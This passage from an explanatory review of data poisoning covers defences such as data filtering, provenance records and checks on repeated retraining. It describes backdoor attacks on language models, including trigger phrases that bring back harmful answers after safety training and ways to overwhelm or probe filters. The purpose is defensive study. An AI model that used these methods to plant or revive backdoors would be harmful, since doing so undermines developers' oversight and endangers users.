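| CIFAR-10, three single-image attacks | at least 480 of 500 | 15–100% | 0–5% |
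| Tiny ImageNet, one single-image attack | 126 of 250 | 30% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, four backdoors | not given | 90–94% | 13–46% |

In the first row, SAGE discarded at most 2% of the training set, although roughly 35% to 50% of what it discarded was clean. One competing method discarded around 40% of the data in some tests. SAGE was less successful against the backdoors, which still worked on up to 46% of images.

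The method depends on the expert's labels being right. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the verified clean set, and they cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. They also assume that the remaining poison resembles the verified examples. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective. The researchers didn't test SAGE against an attacker trying to evade it.

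For a developer who retrains regularly, SAGE seems most useful after an attack has been discovered, because poisoned examples from the last data set could help to find similar ones in the next. Finding the first examples is harder. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the images were poisoned, so an expert who recognised every poisoned image would have to inspect about 200 at random to find two. In Souly and colleagues' largest training set, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 620,000 if the clean documents were of similar length, so finding two would take about 1.2 million inspections. SAGE has been tested only on images, and its results may not apply to text.

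### Recording where data came from

A *provenance record* lists where each item came from, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. If a site turns out to be hostile, the developer can find everything that came from it and leave it out of the next refit, without having to recognise the poison by reading the data. Reliable collection dates would also support Wang and Feizi's voting defence.

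An accurate record can still describe a hostile page. Somebody has to decide which sources to trust, and attackers can influence that decision. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need many websites, and the Pravda network already has about 150 that look independent.

Claims can also spread to sources that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's references and in the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. A developer who excludes every Pravda domain may still train on a Wikipedia article that repeats one of its claims, and the provenance record will list Wikipedia as the source.

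### Filtering text with another model

Developers can also have a model score each document and discard those with low scores. A model that rates writing quality should easily catch the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. It is less likely to flag Graf and colleagues' short exchanges about Boeing and Airbus, or the ordinary prose in which Hu and colleagues hid instructions for their agents. Such a filter also cannot stop subliminal learning.

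Even a very good filter may fail, because the number of poisoned documents that get through matters more than the percentage it catches. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and the filter catches 99% of them, the remaining 250 are enough for the gibberish backdoor. The filter would have to catch 99.6% to let through only 100, which were too few for the backdoor to work. An attacker who expects a 1% miss rate can plant a hundred times as many documents as the attack needs.

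A stricter filter discards more clean text. The largest training set in that experiment would contain about 155 million documents of the same average length. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would flag about 1.55 million clean documents along with 24,750 poisoned ones. More than 98% of the flagged documents would be clean, and people could not check anywhere near that many.

An attacker can choose documents to get past two filters, so adding a second helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. If each independently missed 1%, only two or three of the 25,000 documents would get past both. Koh and colleagues' attacks, however, got past five different outlier filters, and anyone with access to a text filter can test drafts against it, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer sent test messages to find good words. Keeping the filter private makes such testing harder, as does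 refusing to tell contributors which of their documents it rejected.

### Official guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI recommends cleaning training data before use and combining this with provenance records and checks that nobody has altered the data. It mentions retraining as one way to repair a model after a backdoor is detected.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security*, which warns about both split-view and frontrunning poisoning. The agencies advise organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance, verify checksums and use digital signatures to confirm who made each change to a data set. They discuss retraining mainly as a way to keep a model up to date as real-world data drift, and the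 new data need the same checks as the original training set.

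## Does contamination build up or fade over many refits?

Even good curation misses some poison. If each retrained model also inherits something from the last one, small amounts of poison could add up over the years.

### A simple formula for build-up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented example. Let a model's contamination be 1% if it is as contaminated as a fresh model trained on data that are 1% poisoned. Each refit keeps a fraction *a* of the old contamination and adds an amount *p* from new poison that got past curation:

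new level = a × old level + p

If each refit keeps a fraction *a* of the old contamination and adds an amount *p*, the level settles at *p*/(1 − *a*), where each refit removes as much contamination as it adds. Suppose *p* is 0.1%. If the operator retrains from scratch on new data, *a* is zero and the level stays at 0.1%. If continued training keeps 80% of the old contamination, the level settles at 0.5%.

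The old model may also help choose the new data, as when a spam filter trains on its own verdicts. A contaminated model may then accept poison that a clean one would reject. If this extra poison equals *b* times the old model's contamination, the level settles at p/(1 − a − b), but only when a + b is less than 1.

| Carried over (a) | Missed because of old contamination (b) | After 5 refits | After 20 refits | Final level |
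|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.34% | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.41% | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50% | 2.00% | none |

The same numbers determine how quickly contamination fades once the attacker stops. It halves in about three refits when a + b is 0.8 and in about seven when a + b is 0.9. In the last row, it never fades.

Retraining from scratch sets *a* to zero only if the operator discards the old poisoned data. Suppose the operator keeps all past data and 25 poisoned documents get through before each refit. The tenth training set then contains 250 of them, the number that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, even if the poisoned share has stayed the same.

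The level of contamination is only a rough guide to harm. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), researchers trained models of DNA sequences on increasing amounts of poison. No backdoor worked until about 0.35% of the data seen so far was poisoned. In one model, the trigger worked more than 80% of the time at around 0.55% and more than 95% of the time at 0.85% and above. If harm in other models rises as steeply, a final level of 0.1% might do nothing, while 1% might install a reliable backdoor. The number of poisoned sequences rose along with their share, so the thresholds may depend on the number rather than the share, as Souly and colleagues' results would suggest.

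Nobody knows the value of *a* for a commercial model, and it probably differs between kinds of poison. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor barely weakened in later training, while other backdoors quickly disappeared. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) defines the *infection rate* as the fraction of a model's generated text that contains the poison, which is a useful measurement for a developer who trains the next model on that text.

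### Errors that build up by accident

Most research on repeated retraining involves no attacker. It began with the worry that AI-generated text would fill the web and later models trained on it would learn to repeat earlier models' mistakes. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named the resulting decline *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a data set of the same size. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on that text and repeated the process for several generations. The first fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. When later rounds used no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, performance fell only slightly.

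Part of the problem is that rare material disappears. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, the next model and its successors have no example to learn from. Rare backdoor triggers would presumably disappear the same way, along with much that the developer wants to keep.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers usually add new data to the old data instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, starting from fresh weights each time. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on real stories kept rising. When they added the output to the original stories and all earlier output, the error stayed the same or fell. An image generator still got worse with accumulated data, but much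 more slowly than when the data was replaced.

They also calculated how errors build up in a model that fits a straight-line relationship. If synthetic data replace the old data, every refit adds the same amount to the average squared error. If the data accumulate, the second refit adds a quarter as much as the first, the third adds a ninth, and so on, so the total added never exceeds about 1.64 times the first addition.

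| Training data at each refit | Squared error added after 100 refits, relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 100 |
| Only synthetic data, but more each time | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | 1.6 |

In the middle row, the error keeps growing without limit, though slowly, so a larger data set is not enough by itself. Keeping the original data stops the growth. This remains a standard remedy, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends accumulating real data. But synthetic text is still worse than real text, even when collapse is avoided. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a large accumulation of synthetic data is worse than one trained only on real data.

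Accidental errors point in different directions and partly cancel out, so a squared error 100 times that of a single refit, reached after 100 refits, means the model has moved only about ten times as far. An attacker who pushed the model in the same direction every time could move it 100 times as far as in a single refit if nothing pulled it back. Keeping old data can pull it back, but only to the extent that the old data are clean.

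### How much real data is enough?

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, worked out how much real data keeps a model stable under continued training. At every refit, the model learns from the same real data and a fresh batch of its own output. They proved that a model that starts close enough to the best achievable one will stay near it if:

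λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here λ is the number of synthetic items for each real one, and ε measures how far the best achievable model is from the real data. The constants L and α describe how sensitive the fit is to changes in the data and in the weights. With a perfect model, ε would be zero and the condition would be λ < 1/2, so synthetic data would have to make up less than a third of the total. As ε grows, the condition requires a larger share of real data.

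In the perfect case, each refit multiplies the remaining error by at most λ/(1 − λ). With one synthetic item for every four real ones, this multiplier is a third. Each refit also adds some new error, because the data are limited and training is imperfect. Bertrand and colleagues derive a limit for the total error that has the same form as the build-up formula, with this multiplier in place of *a*.

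Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues later extended the proof to larger synthetic shares, for models that can fit the real data closely enough, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). For a perfect model, their multiplier equals the synthetic share of the data. By the build-up formula, errors would then grow to at most twice their one-refit size if half the data were synthetic, and to at most ten times that size if 90% were.

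These conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, a generator trained on small everyday images stayed stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. The same type of generator, trained on faces, was stable only with fewer than one synthetic image for every two real ones.

The theory assumes that the real data are clean. If an attacker had poisoned them, then by the same mathematics the model would stay close to a poisoned one, because stability means only that the model stops drifting.

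### When users choose what the next model learns

People often select AI output before it enters a training set. For example, an image generator may offer four pictures, and only the one the user picks may end up in a public collection. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model trained only on such choices moves towards whatever its users like best and gradually stops producing anything else.

Suppose a model makes two kinds of image, and users are twice as likely to pick any given image of the first kind as one of the second. If they choose from many candidates, the ratio of the first kind to the second doubles each time the model is refit on their picks. If the first kind starts at 10% of the output, it makes up 99% after ten refits.

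Ferbach and colleagues saw this happen with an image generator. A program simulated users who preferred aeroplanes, and after ten refits the model produced almost only aeroplanes. In another test, the program favoured images that an automatic classifier could label confidently. Some categories still crowded out others, although the program was not explicitly set to favour any category. Mixing in real images kept the proportions roughly even.

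Suppose that a fifth of the choices in the two-kinds example come from attackers who always pick the second kind. The first kind then stops growing at 60% of the output. At that point, honest users pick it 75% of the time, and since they make 80% of the choices, it gets 60% of all choices. The attackers keep the model from fully matching its users' tastes, but they can't take it over.

The attackers in Wei and Zhang's *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) achieved much more with the same share. The platform learned a reward model from users' comparisons of pairs of images and used it at each refit to select 25,000 of the generator's 50,000 images for training. The simulated users ranked the ten image categories in a fixed order, with scores from 10 down to 1. A rival company reversed 20% of the comparisons, choosing the ones that would most distort the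 learned preferences without making them look suspicious.

After one refit, the average score was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. An even mix of the ten categories would score 5.5, so a single attacked refit left the output about as popular as a random mix. The score kept falling as the attack continued, and the model eventually produced mostly the three least popular categories. This attack used carefully chosen votes. Reversing a random 20% of comparisons did much less damage over repeated refits, and the model still produced a reasonable number of images from the two favourite categories.

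In Wei and Zhang's theory, the result depends on the covariance between attackers' choices and honest users' preferences. The model is still guaranteed to converge to the users' favourites if the two tend to agree, but not if they tend to disagree. Adding real images moved the output back towards an even mix, but not towards what users wanted. That may be acceptable to a developer who mainly wants to avoid being steered.

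The quality of the images hardly changed under attack, so a quality check would not have revealed the problem. But the attacker could learn the users' tastes from its own customers and adjust the attack after every refit, and those tastes stayed fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies tastes that shift along with the model. In that case, honest users could get used to an attacker's changes and stop voting against them.

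### Poison that waits for a later update

The build-up formula treats contamination as measurable after each refit, but Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that stays hidden until it is complete. They targeted an image classifier that updated on each new batch of 100 images.

The attacker slightly altered the images in 1,000 successive batches. The model still learned its normal task from them, so its accuracy stayed within the usual range, but each batch also moved the weights towards a state in which learning from one particular future batch would damage the model's performance on everything else. When that batch arrived, a single update cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the preparation, one poisoned batch cut it only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

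The final batch was clean, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing. An operator who noticed the collapse could restore the model from just before the update, but that model would still be primed to fail. The attack depends on the order of the batches, so retraining from scratch on the same images in random order would probably defeat it. Pang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and control over every batch in the preparation phase, which few real attackers would have.

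A language model also goes through several rounds of training on data from different sources. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when an attacker poisons more than one round. They first fine-tuned four open models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. In some of these, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. When they poisoned 90 of the refusals (2%), the trigger produced a harmful answer more than 90% of the time.

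Clean preference training then reduced the attack's success to nearly zero in all four models, and so did clean reinforcement learning. By that measure, *a* would be close to zero. But the backdoor was easy to bring back. The results for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, were:

| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success after preference training |
|---|---|---|
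| 0.5% | none | near 0% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | near 100% |

Poisoning 1% of the preference pairs was not enough to reach full success without poison in the first round. The two attacks depended on each other even more with reinforcement learning, where poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect by itself but worked if the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusals.

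Sanderson and colleagues argue that developers who test each stage separately will underestimate the danger. A success rate near zero didn't mean that the old contamination had gone, as with the image backdoors that Min and colleagues revived.

Two or three rounds are far fewer than a product might go through over several years. Repeated retraining is a particular concern in *self-play*, where a model generates its own tasks or answers and learns from the results. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that such a system could replay poisoned examples, reward them and pass them on to later rounds, but presents this as an open research question.

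### How often to retrain

Spam filters can retrain very often because each refit takes little compute. Stalwart's default schedule comes to about 730 updates a year. Large language models take far more compute to train and are retrained far less often. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that Meta trained its first three generations of Llama, released in 2023 and 2024, on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens.

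For a model of a given size, the cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens costs about as much as 150 rounds of continued training on 100 billion tokens each. Developers of large models therefore have a reason to choose continued training, which is cheaper per round but can carry old poison forward.

Frequent retraining is most useful against evasion, where the attacker has to find a new trick after every refit. Suppose a spammer needs three days to find a new list of good words, and each refit makes the old list useless. With monthly retraining, the spammer has a working list 90% of the time. Weekly retraining reduces this to 57%, and retraining every three days to zero. Lowd and Meek hoped for this last case, where the filter adapts faster than the spammer.

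How much frequent refitting helps against poisoning depends on what the operator does in each refit. In the build-up example, each monthly refit kept 80% of the old contamination and added 0.1%. The table shows what happens if the operator switches to four refits a month, each with a quarter of the month's new data.

| Schedule | New poison per refit | Carried over per refit | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
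| Monthly | 0.1% | 80% | 0.50% |
| Weekly, with a quarter of the training each time | 0.025% | 94.6% | 0.46% |
| Weekly, with a full month's training each time, using extra clean old data | 0.025% | 80% | 0.125% |
| Weekly, with a quarter of the training and checks that miss twice as much | 0.05% | 94.6% | 0.92% |

Splitting the same amount of training into smaller steps barely changes contamination. Doing more clean training at each step reduces it a lot, but takes four times as much computation. If the faster schedule weakens the checks, contamination nearly doubles.

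Faster retraining also makes each batch smaller, so people can still have as much time to read each item. But it usually shortens the delay between collecting an item and training on it. That delay is useful because other people may discover the poison in the meantime, as with the delayed Wikipedia snapshots that Carlini and colleagues suggested. An operator can keep this benefit by retraining every day on week-old data. The model will then learn about new spam more slowly, so a filter fighting a fast-moving campaign may need a shorter delay than a language model learning general knowledge.

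Small batches can also be harder to check automatically. Laishram and Phoha place a filter between the buffer of new data and the retraining step. The filter groups similar examples and removes those whose labels don't fit their group. If a model learns from each example as it arrives, such a filter has no group to compare the example with unless the operator keeps earlier data.

Every update also gives an attacker another chance to see what worked. Bose and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a model may still be able to infer its hidden settings and choose the next poison accordingly. A developer that releases updates less often than it trains them would give attackers less feedback and could still test each new version internally.

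Frequent refits are especially useful after an operator has found the poison. If the operator removes it from the data and retrains from scratch, a weekly schedule replaces the bad model within seven days, while a monthly one could leave it in use for most of a month. With continued training, the schedule matters much less. In the example above, contamination takes about three months to halve whether the operator retrains weekly or monthly, unless each weekly refit includes more clean training.

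If a drop in performance triggers the refit, an attacker may be able to choose when it happens. A spammer could plant poison in the buffer, then send a wave of disguised spam to lower the filter's performance and make the operator retrain on the poison. A minimum holding period for new data would make this harder, because the refit would use only data collected before the wave began.
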